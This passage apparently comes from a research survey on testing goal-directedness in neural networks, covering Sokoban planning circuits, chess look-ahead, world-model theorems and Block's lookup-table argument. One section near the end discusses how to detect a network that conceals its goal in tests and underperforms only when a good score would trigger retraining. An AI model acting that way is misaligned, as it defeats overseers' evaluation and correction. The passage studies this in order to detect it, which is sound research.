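Patching all layers reveals little about a map. Replacing all the activity at the grid symbols is almost the same as giving the model a different grid to read, and replacing all the activity just before the answer may only transfer a decision the model has already made. The probe decoded the map from the end of the prompt, where the main text implies that patching had no effect. One possible reason is that the model can still read the original grid while it reasons. The decoded map may therefore be a copy that the model doesn't use, and a probe cannot rule this out.

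Single-layer patches work in some other language models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) redirected models writing rhyming couplets to a different rhyme by patching one layer at the last word of the first line. Patches at the line break that follows had little effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but in Gemma-3-27B the effect moved to the line break from about layer 30. The Gemma result is better evidence of a plan, because the last word determines the rhyme and patching there is close to changing the input. Since single-layer patches worked in these models, the failure in GPT-OSS-20B may be specific to the task or to the places where the researchers looked.

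To complete the check on GPT-OSS-20B, researchers could calculate MEG for several candidate goals, such as the goal square and the key, on grids that distinguish them. Prompts that swap the meanings of "left" and "right" would test whether the policy follows the effects of actions, and grids that wall the model in would test whether it stops responding to the goal when no move can help. Finding activity that works as a map would be harder. Researchers could start with the model's reasoning, moving the goal represented there, predicting the next moves from the edited map, and checking whether the model makes them.

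### Plans in a Sokoban network

Studies of networks that play Sokoban provide much stronger evidence about internals. In this puzzle, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks use an architecture called DRC, which keeps a memory from step to step and updates it three times before each move. They learn from reward alone, without being given a model of how moves change the board. Yet they solve more puzzles when they get extra time before moving, which suggests planning.

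In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside such a network. They counted a system as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by those sequences when it acts. They did not apply a formal criterion of agency.

The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each probe had 160 parameters and used only the network's activity for that square. To check how much the probes could compute without the network, the researchers trained others on the raw picture of the board, and these did far worse. When the network was made to wait five steps before its first move, the probes' predictions of its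 later behaviour gradually improved, as one would expect if the network was refining a plan.

To test whether the plans guide behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the network took the short route. They then edited its activity using the directions that the probes had learned, marking the short route as never used and the start of the long one as used. An edit counted as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. There were 200 levels for the player's route and 200 for the route of a box:

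| Layer edited | Player's route | Same, with random probes | Box's route | Same, with random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

A control is necessary because even random probes, which made arbitrary edits of a similar size, sent the player the long way about 30 per cent of the time. That rate varied enormously between probes, but the trained probes still succeeded much more often. Because the network had to finish the level, the result shows that the edits changed its route without stopping it from getting the boxes onto the targets.

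Evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues give examples in which it seems to plan a direct route, detect that it is blocked and replace it, but these are selected cases. Testing the part of their definition that concerns predicted consequences required a closer look at how the network builds its plans.

### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, provided this for another DRC network. Its memory has 96 channels, each holding one number per square of the board. They inspected all 96 and found that 59 represent future paths. In a "box right" channel, for instance, a high number on a square means that the network will push a box right from there. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can store two different pushes that it will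 make from the same square at different times.

When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels by 41.3 per cent. The difference is therefore not just a matter of numbers. They then edited the channels in 10,000 situations to make the network take a different action:

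| Activity edited | Success in changing the action as intended |
|---|---|
| Channels that hold the next action for the whole board | 99.7% |
| Channels that hold the next action at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player path channels | 88.1% |
| Box path channels only | 86.3% |
| Player path channels only | 53.2% |
| Box probe from earlier work | 82.5% |
| Player probe from earlier work | 20.7% |

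The 88.1 per cent for path channels is the important result. The channels with the highest scores hold a decision that the network has already made, so their scores are the weakest evidence of planning. Player path channels score lower because they matter only when the player is not pushing a box, and the test included situations where it was pushing one.

Taufeeque and colleagues also read the planning procedure from the weights:

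1. The network marks short stretches of path next to the boxes, the player and the targets.
2. Small grids of weights, called kernels, lengthen these stretches by copying activity to the next square in the channel's direction. Paths grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until they meet.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases it, so that another path can grow.
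4. Where paths compete for a square, the stronger one suppresses the others.

The second and third steps amount to part of a world model, since the kernels encode where each push leads and which pushes are impossible. To test the third step, the researchers took cases where a plan had suddenly weakened, drawn from 512 levels, and made the negative activity positive. This stopped the weakening in 85.1 per cent of cases for the long-term channels but only 48.9 per cent for the short-term ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative activity in those channels. Together with the first test, this provides good evidence, which the earlier study lacked, that the network rejects paths because of where they lead.

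According to the mechanistic explanation, the network takes the first route to connect a box with a target. Short routes usually connect first, so the network normally takes them. Each step also slightly reduces its reward, so an observer would naturally suppose that it prefers short routes. The researchers tested the explanation on a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares. They started the network with both routes already in its memory except for the last two squares of each, and it chose the 13-square route. When the long route lacked three squares and the short one lacked two, it chose the short one.

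A behavioural score on ordinary levels could hardly have distinguished these two preferences. Examining the circuit showed where to look for a difference, but the experimenters introduced the state that separates them, and it may never occur in play.

The explanation also helps to separate goals from ability. The network fails a certain zigzag level when the grid is larger than 15 × 15, because it trained only on small boards and its paths fade before they reach the target. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let it solve such levels up to 25 × 25. The original failure would have lowered a goal-directedness score based on success. However, the network's own output stage cannot handle larger boards, so the researchers were, strictly speaking, testing a different system, in which they had replaced that stage with a small probe that predicted the network's next action with 77.9 per cent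 accuracy.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser and present it as proof that agentic mesa-optimisers exist. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019 for a trained system that itself optimises for some goal. Taufeeque and colleagues' evidence for planning supports much of the claim, but the term comes with no formal test, so the claim is not a verdict in the sense used here. The claim also covers the network's values. Taufeeque and colleagues point to a learned value function in the path activity, which differs from the training reward because it does not depend on a path's length. Elsewhere in the paper, they more cautiously describe only a similarity to a value function.

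### Working out a verdict for the Sokoban network

Taufeeque and colleagues claim only a partial account of the network, although *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) describes their work as a full circuit-level account. They could not interpret 21 of the channels, and they cannot explain when the network switches from one box to another or why tiny changes to an obstacle sometimes alter its plan. They found the same main structures in four more networks trained from different random starting points, but they did not find a rule that predicts every move.

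Even so, the explanation is detailed enough to predict part of the causal test's result. Moving a wall changes what a push can achieve, and moving a target changes which squares are worth reaching. Both changes appear in the network's input, and the explanation implies that its paths will grow differently in response, so the frozen network should adapt.

The explanation predicts that the frozen network will not adapt if the "left" and "right" commands swap effects. The picture of the board does not show the swap, and the kernels tie each channel to a fixed direction. Suppose the player stands in a corridor and the plan takes it to the right. The network commands "right" and the player moves left. The network plans again from the new position and commands "right" once more, until the player reaches the wall. The prediction could be wrong, because the network has a memory and some of its channels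 remain unexplained.

The remaining part of the causal test requires a situation in which no action affects whether the goal is achieved, such as a level whose only box is stuck in a corner. If the network pursues targets because its actions can get boxes onto them, moving the target in such a level should not affect its behaviour. The published explanation does not establish whether it would. Paths might still grow from the target and influence where the player goes, even though the box can never follow them.

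The experiment needed to complete the check is therefore quite practical. Researchers could use levels with one box, which avoids the problem of switching between boxes, and write down the predicted moves for changed walls, moved targets, swapped controls and stuck boxes. They could then run the network to test the predictions. The same records would be enough to calculate MEG or the probability that the network is an agent rather than a device.

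Researchers could also check the world model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives an algorithm that takes the policy of a system that can achieve many goals and recovers an approximate model of how its environment responds to actions. The approximation improves with the system's performance and the complexity of the goals it can achieve. If researchers treated different arrangements of targets as different goals, they could compare the model recovered from the Sokoban network's choices with the one in its kernels. The two models should match on which pushes are possible, unless the policy relies on parts of the network that nobody has explained.

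### The earlier maze and chess studies

This work builds on two earlier studies, neither of which applied a formal criterion of agency. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined a network that steers a mouse through a maze to cheese. Other researchers had trained 15 such networks, each with 3.5 million parameters. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner for the first network. For the others, it was somewhere in a top-right region that grew from 2 × 2 squares for the second network to 15 × 15 for the fifteenth. The study concentrated on the fifth network.

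This training makes "go to the cheese" and "go to the top-right corner" hard to tell apart. Taufeeque and colleagues observe that this study and similar ones on board games found concepts inside networks without analysing the algorithms the networks had learned. The 15 networks are still well suited to checking MEG and circuit explanations together. Researchers could place the cheese all over the maze, calculate each network's MEG for the cheese and for the corner, and predict both scores from its circuits. As the training area grows, the cheese score should presumably rise relative to the corner score, and a correct explanation should show what changed inside the networks.

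*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source chess program, looks ahead. This network suggests a move without running the program's separate search. The researchers selected puzzles that have a single best line of play and are hard to judge without considering later moves. The network's activity encoded future moves in that line, and patching activity at the squares where those moves end had an unusually large effect on the network's choice.

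They did not describe how the look-ahead works or test whether the network compares different lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined the second question and reported evidence that the network considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

A network can have a look-ahead mechanism and not follow it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on "forgotten puzzles", where the network gives the right move only a residual probability, to find out whether look-ahead fails in these puzzles or works normally and is then overridden. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. If so, anyone who predicted the network's moves from the look-ahead circuit alone would get these puzzles wrong, and might give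 the network too high a score for pursuing victory.

The original puzzles are also a poor sample for judging agency, because Jenner and colleagues chose them to favour look-ahead. A joint check would use ordinary positions and score how well the goal of winning predicts the network's moves, with a stronger chess program estimating each move's chance of success. Researchers would then disable the look-ahead components and recalculate the score. If look-ahead makes the network play to win, the score should fall by the amount the explanation predicts. If the score hardly changes, most of the apparent goal-directedness comes from learned habits of play, and the look-ahead circuit explains only the difficult positions where Jenner and colleagues found it.

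## What to conclude when behaviour and mechanism disagree

A network may meet a behavioural criterion for agency even though nobody can find a circuit in it that uses a goal, or researchers may find such a circuit in a network that behaves like a device. Whether either case is a contradiction depends on what meeting or failing the criterion implies about a network's internals.

### What competent behaviour implies

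Two theorems connect competent behaviour with world models. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision in an environment that an experimenter can change. Their theorem has four main assumptions:

- The decision affects the agent's utility directly and changes nothing else that matters to it.
- The best policy depends on how the environment works.
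- The agent knows which change the experimenter has made.
- Its regret stays below δ under every local intervention and every random mixture of them. A local intervention alters one variable by a rule that refers to no other variable, for example by setting it to a constant or reversing it.

The agent's policies then determine an approximate causal model, with an error that grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

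We can model the mouse on ice without breaking the first assumption, even though the mouse's choice affects where it lands. We use one chance variable for whether the ice reverses the step and another for which side has the cheese. The model then needs no variable for the landing square, and the choice affects only utility.

The proof uses the mixtures at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an observer knows that the ice usually carries the mouse the way it steps, but not that the cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The observer tells the mouse that the cheese will be placed as usual with probability r, and otherwise on the left. The chance of finding it on the right is then 0.9r, so the best choice switches from right to left when r falls below 0.556. An observer who finds the switch there can calculate that q = 0.5/0.556 = 0.9. If the ice carries the mouse the way it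 steps with probability p = 0.75, and the mouse may have a regret of up to 0.02, it could switch anywhere between r = 0.533 and r = 0.578, and the observer could only place q between 0.865 and 0.938. The observer can find p by asking similar questions about the ice.

The other theorem, from *General agents contain world models*, concerns new goals in an unchanging world. The agent sees the full state of an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other. It receives goals made up of as many as n sub-goals, and achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. Its policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

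√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.20 when n = 11 and 0.065 when n = 101. For a rare transition with P = 0.01, the bound at n = 101 is 0.015, which is larger than P, so even a very capable agent need not have learned that the transition can happen.

In this proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose the mouse must step right from the middle square 20 times, returning to the middle each time. Its first action commits it to one of two goals, landing on the right at most k times or more than k times. If each step succeeds with probability p = 0.75, the probability of at most 14 landings is 0.38 and that of at most 15 is 0.59. A competent mouse therefore switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at k = 15, and the observer can infer that about 15 steps in 20 succeed.

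Richens and colleagues tested a version of this algorithm on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, yet the algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action, and Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of such an agent, even an optimal one, may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. They also assumed full observation and a deterministic policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim by relaxing these assumptions.

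A verdict of "agent" is usually based on much weaker evidence than these theorems assume. The mouse that always goes right can get the maximum MEG score on ordinary ice without any information about ice. Inferring a world model from a verdict also requires showing that the system succeeded across a wide range of changed worlds or new goals.

Even then, the observer recovers the model by querying the policy and learns nothing about where it is in the network. Someone with a complete list of bus fares may be able to work out the distances between stops, even if nobody wrote them down. Similarly, an observer may be able to work out an environment's transition probabilities from a network's choices, even if no circuit stores them. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. A failed search for a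 world-model circuit is therefore compatible with both theorems.

### What recorded behaviour leaves open

The observer in these proofs can ask what the agent would do in an enormous range of cases, but real observers have records from only one environment or a few. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what such records can establish. It generously assumes that the system acts on a causal model, chooses whatever is best according to that model, and is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where it trained.

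In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the outcome also depends on blood pressure. The AI may have learned either of two causal models, which agree completely about ordinary patients, including how often each outcome occurs with each level of blood pressure. The models differ about what would happen if a second drug fixed every patient's blood pressure at one level. Their equations give these chances of a good outcome:

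| Situation | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure fixed, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed, second model | 80% | 40% |

The AI will keep using treatment 1 if it has the first model and switch to treatment 0 if it has the second. Records from ordinary patients cannot show which it will do, however many there are.

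Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for when such records rule out at least one decision in a changed environment. Records rule out more when they come from several environments, or when the value the intervention imposes was already common in training. If the AI is told only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, the records rule out nothing. The same is true if the AI pursues a proxy, such as its own notion of recovery, instead of the outcome the observers measure, unless the observers know something about how the two are related.

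These limits give even someone who cares only about behaviour a good reason to study a network's internals. If researchers could show by intervention that the AI's circuits implement the second model, they could predict the switch to treatment 0 before any patient took the second drug. Bellot and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to a lack of information about the mechanisms that produce decisions.

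### Block's lookup table

An observer who knew what a system would do in every possible situation would escape these limits. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argues that even this would not be enough to establish intelligence. His target is the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything said to it. The argument runs as follows:

1. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour.
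2. A large enough team could therefore, in principle, list every conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible.
3. A simple machine could store the list, find a conversation that begins like the current one, and type the next reply from it.
4. This machine can respond sensibly to anything an interrogator types within the hour.
5. The machine is not intelligent, because its programmers thought of every reply.
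6. Therefore, the ability to respond sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

Block extends the argument from typing to behaviour in general. He notes that eyes and ears could deliver information in small discrete steps, as a digital camera does, without making their owner any less intelligent. The number of possible experiences in a given time would then be finite too, and a robot could look up its response to each.

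Block denies that his conclusion reflects prejudice against unfamiliar minds. Martians whose thinking worked quite differently from ours could still be intelligent, because he rules out only one way of producing behaviour. He compares his lookup-table machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they are not evidence of his own ability.

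Block's argument is about intelligence, but it is easy to apply to agency. A table could store the best action for a goal after every possible history, as the third mouse network does for nine cases. A criterion based only on behaviour could not distinguish this table from a planner.

One reply is that no such table could exist. If an interrogator had only ten possible remarks at each of 100 turns, the table would need about 10^100 branches. McDermott (2013) reports in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot therefore concluded that the argument matters only to someone who defines thinking by behaviour. Behaviour could still be reliable evidence of thinking in the actual world. Other philosophers have proposed that, to count as thinking, a program must also be reasonably small, so that it has to compress the information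 it stores.

If we use a criterion of agency as evidence, one objection is that a network could meet it with a lookup table, and the size of the table needed is a strong reply. An area of 13 × 13 squares, each either wall or floor, has 2^169 possible layouts, or about 7 × 10^50. No network has enough weights to store an answer for each, so a network that finds its way through newly generated layouts must exploit some regularity. This rules out a pure lookup table but leaves most other possibilities open, including a collection of rules of thumb that contains nothing like a goal.

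The size reply also doesn't help someone who offers behaviour as a definition, because a definition has to be correct even for systems that are merely possible. McDermott has a reply that would help. Suppose researchers write a program that models a human mind, and another program automatically converts it into a table of its responses. Nobody thought of the responses in advance, so Block's reason for denying that the machine is intelligent no longer applies. McDermott thinks such a table may just be an optimised version of the original program, with whatever mental states the original had.

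This is a good objection to the claim that the programmers supply all the intelligence. It leaves open whether the table inherits the original program's intelligence or only records what an intelligent program would have done. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that we should judge the machine's intelligence by the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not of its internal processes. Block's argument thus shows that a behavioural definition counts the table as intelligent, a consequence some philosophers accept.

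### When the verdict is "agent" but no goal circuit turns up

A trained network may pass a criterion of agency, even after careful remeasurement, although its known circuits include nothing that uses a goal. A researcher who finds a mismatch like this can usually do something more useful than argue about definitions.

The researcher should first check whether the tests were too narrow, because this takes the least work. The q-only mouse network looked like an agent until the experimenter included reversed ice, so the explanation of its circuit was right and the early verdict was misleading. In general, the researcher should use the known circuits to find a change that should make the network fail, and then try it. If the network fails as predicted, the tests were too narrow, but if it adapts, the explanation is incomplete.

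A permissive criterion would produce the same mismatch on any set of tests. Researchers can check for this by applying the criterion to comparison systems whose workings are known, such as a fixed rule or a network trained on a task without consequences. Under the causal test, for example, even an image classifier counts as an agent when it is considered together with its training. If most of the comparison systems pass, researchers can learn little about this particular network from its verdict. If they fail, the mismatch more likely comes from the explanation.

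If the search for circuits was incomplete, the researcher should test whether the explained parts are sufficient. The researcher keeps those parts as they are, replaces the activity of everything else with activity from unrelated runs, and repeats the behavioural tests. Replacing so much activity can damage a network for reasons unrelated to goals, so the researcher should also run the test keeping random sets of parts of the same size, for comparison. If the network stops pursuing the goal, the explained parts are not enough. The goal heads in the coding model turned out not to be indispensable, which suggests that a list of explained parts can be incomplete.

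Conversely, the explained parts may reproduce the behaviour in every test even though none of them represents a goal. Then many small rules together produce behaviour that looks like pursuing a goal, and there is no mistake to find. A reactive Go network, for example, could be easiest to describe as a player who wants to win.

Finally, the network may use a goal that is spread over so many parts that patching any one of them seems to do nothing. Suppose 100 attention heads each add 0.01 to a total, and the network goes right unless the total is below zero. Replacing one head's output with its output from a run with the opposite goal lowers the total from 1.00 to 0.98, and the network changes direction only after more than 50 heads have been patched. An experimenter who records only the chosen action will miss the effect of the first 50 patches, but one who records the total, or the probability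 of going right, will see it fall with each patch.

Experimenters can distinguish a distributed goal from a compact circuit that nobody has found yet by replacing different numbers of parts of the network and measuring the effect. If the goal is distributed, the effect grows steadily with the number of parts replaced, whichever parts they choose, whereas with a compact circuit, a small set of parts produces most of the effect. They have to stop well short of replacing everything, because doing so is nearly the same as giving the network a different input, as happened with the patches to all layers of GPT-OSS-20B.

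### When a goal-like circuit turns up but the verdict is "device"

Mechanistic analysis may also find a goal that doesn't show in the network's behaviour, and this has several possible causes. The network may pursue the goal badly. The circuit may represent a goal that later parts of the network don't use. The tests may not have included situations where the goal would affect behaviour. Or the network may be concealing the goal, a possibility that *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* gives as a reason not to rely on behaviour alone.

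Four experiments separate these causes. The researcher can make the task easier, add tests in which the goal favours a different action from the network's usual habits, remove every sign that the situation is a test, and patch a different goal into the circuit. The table gives the result to expect if only one cause is at work:

| Cause | Easier task | Goal conflicts with habit | No sign of a test | Different goal patched in |
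|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak capability | looks like an agent | little change | little change | actions shift, but often fail |
| Unused representation | little change | little change | little change | no effect in any test |
| Tests never engage the goal | little change | looks like an agent | little change | effect only in the new tests |
| Concealment | little change | little change while it looks like a test | looks like an agent | effect mainly when nothing looks like a test |

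Patching can reveal a weak capability that is easy to miss from scores alone. Suppose a network sends the mouse towards the cheese 60 per cent of the time, which gives a MEG score of only 0.03 bits. The experimenter then edits the circuit to represent cheese on the right instead of the left, and the mouse goes right in 60 per cent of runs, up from 40. With 200 runs of each kind, that difference would be about four times its standard error. The network is using the signal, but poorly, which is why its score is low. Everitt and colleagues' measure, which compares a system with what its own abilities would allow, would be the better criterion for this network.

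A network may also use a goal representation even though another mechanism overrides its effect on behaviour. In the chess network's "forgotten puzzles", learned habits apparently override a look-ahead mechanism. A researcher who suspects this can test it by weakening the habit, while leaving the goal representation intact, and checking whether the behaviour then follows the goal. If it does, it would be wrong to describe the representation as unused.

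It is easy to accidentally design tests that a system can pass by habit without pursuing the goal, for example by always putting the cheese on the right. The mechanistic explanation helps identify which feature the circuit responds to, and so in which situations the goal and the habit would lead to different actions.

Concealment is the hardest cause to establish. A network may behave differently in tests and in ordinary use simply because the prompts are worded differently. The difference counts as concealment only if it serves the goal. An experimenter could therefore keep the wording almost the same and vary the consequences of a good score. In some versions, a good score would lead to retraining that removes the goal, and in others it would have no effect. If the network does badly only when a good score would lead to retraining, the cause is probably concealment. If researchers know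 which internal signal separates tests from ordinary use, they can also set that signal to its ordinary-use value during a test, with random edits of the same size as a control.

A network that hides its goal only when hiding is useful is adapting to the effects of its actions, as an agent does under the causal test. Once the tests cover situations where hiding is useful and situations where it isn't, the result should change from "device" to "agent", and behaviour and mechanism no longer disagree. Concealment is therefore a special case of narrow testing, although the network helps to make the tests narrow.

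### Who would revise what

Sometimes the mismatch remains after all these experiments. If the explanation predicts the wrong behaviour, everyone should agree that it needs correcting or extending. The philosophical disagreement is about explanations that predict the behaviour correctly but don't seem to fit the verdict about agency.

People who think behaviour should settle the question would keep the criterion's verdict. If a network made up of small rules is classed as an agent, then small rules are one way to build an agent. If the verdict is "device" for a network with a goal-like circuit, then the circuit was misnamed. An advantage of this position is that anyone can repeat the tests, even without access to the network's weights. But it is most plausible when applied to behaviour in all situations, which nobody ever observes. Someone who holds it still needs evidence about internals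 to predict untested behaviour, as in the medical example, and has to accept that Block's table could be an agent.

Others would define goal-directedness by internal structure. The forum post *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* defines a system as mechanistically goal-directed if we can separate it into a goal and an optimisation process that pursues it. The goal's representation should be fairly compact, and the process should work in a wide range of environments. On this view, a network of small rules is not goal-directed however well it does in tests, so the researcher would overrule the criterion. An unused representation wouldn't qualify either, since nothing in the network pursues it.

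It is hard to tell when a network really has these two parts. Several circuits may explain the same behaviour equally well, and with a permissive enough map, researchers can find a goal in almost any network. A structural definition therefore needs agreed limits on how researchers may divide up a network, but interpretability research has none yet.

The post uses a behavioural concept alongside the structural one. It explains the difference with finite automata, which are machines that move between a fixed number of states as they read symbols. In each state, a deterministic automaton has one next state for each symbol, while a nondeterministic one may have several. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent, but the equivalent of a 10-state automaton may need up to 1,024 states. Inputs and outputs alone are not enough to tell which kind a machine is inside. The post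 classes a machine as nondeterministic in its behaviour if the nondeterministic description is much simpler than the deterministic one. Whether its mechanism is also nondeterministic depends on how it works inside. A deterministic machine that imitates a nondeterministic one can therefore be nondeterministic in its behaviour but deterministic in its mechanism.

If goal-directed behaviour and goal-directed mechanism are separate concepts, the reactive Go network can have the first and perhaps lack the second without contradiction. How the two are related is then an empirical question. The post conjectures that, for sufficiently complicated goals in sufficiently varied environments, systems with goal-directed behaviour will also have goal-directed mechanisms. It leaves open whether a collection of rules of thumb could reliably achieve such goals. The Sokoban network is one case that fits the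 conjecture, but a network that passed equally varied tests using only local rules would be evidence against it.

The post says that a maze solver might search systematically or use good rules of thumb and behave the same either way. A commenter who had helped write the literature review behind the post objected that the two solvers would behave differently in some mazes, and that if they never did, their internal differences would be irrelevant. The first claim is usually right in practice, and is the reason to look for a maze where the solvers behave differently. Block would reject the second claim and say that internal differences can matter even when behaviour is always the same.

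Keeping two concepts seems the best policy for research, since it records both results. But it can also help a researcher defend a bad explanation. If their "planner" circuit predicts the wrong moves, they could claim that the network is a planner only in the mechanistic sense. The adequacy condition rules out this defence, because a complete explanation has to predict the behaviour whichever concept the researcher prefers.

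### When agreement proves nothing

Agreement between an explanation and a criterion can be as misleading as disagreement if researchers used the criterion to produce the explanation. Suppose they disable each part of a network in turn, label the parts whose removal lowers the MEG score most as the goal circuit, and then report that the circuit and the criterion agree. That agreement was guaranteed because they chose the parts for their effect on the score.

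Some of the chosen parts may have no real effect. If disabling any of 1,000 parts makes no difference to the score, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.05 bits, the largest apparent drop among them will be about 0.16 bits by chance. Measuring the chosen parts again on new tests would correct this error. The agreement would still not be independent, because the remaining parts may have been chosen only because disabling them lowers the score, and this may happen because it damages the network's vision or memory.

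Agreement with the verdict supports an explanation more strongly when a wrong explanation would have been less likely to agree. Suppose a correct explanation always matches the verdict and a wrong one matches it half the time. A researcher who starts with even odds should raise the probability that the explanation is correct to two thirds after seeing a match. But if the researcher adjusted the explanation until it matched, a wrong one would also match every time, so the probability should stay at one half.

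One side of the comparison can also influence the other in less obvious ways. Someone may train an alignment map to fit a causal model that already contains a goal, or read the circuit's label before naming the goal and then score the network only for that goal.

Richens and colleagues suspect that interpretability research involves circular reasoning. Researchers often conclude that a network has a world model because it acts as if the world has changed after they edit its internal representation. Richens and colleagues argue that requiring this consistency amounts to assuming that the network acts well under interventions, and Richens and Everitt's theorem shows that this assumption already implies a causal world model. The warning applies when researchers assume consistency in order to interpret an edit, but it is too strong for an experiment that could have failed. When researchers edited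 Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, its predictions might have stayed the same or become nonsense, but they changed to fit the edited position.

Researchers can still use a criterion of agency to decide where to look for circuits, provided they test the result on something that played no part in the search. One person could find the circuit, and another, who has not seen any scores, could use it to predict how the network will act in new situations. The prediction should include the specific mistakes the network will make when someone patches in the wrong goal. If a mouse controlled by the network walks to the exact square where the experimenter moved its internal goal, there are far fewer possible explanations than for a score that falls when the experimenter disables part of the network.
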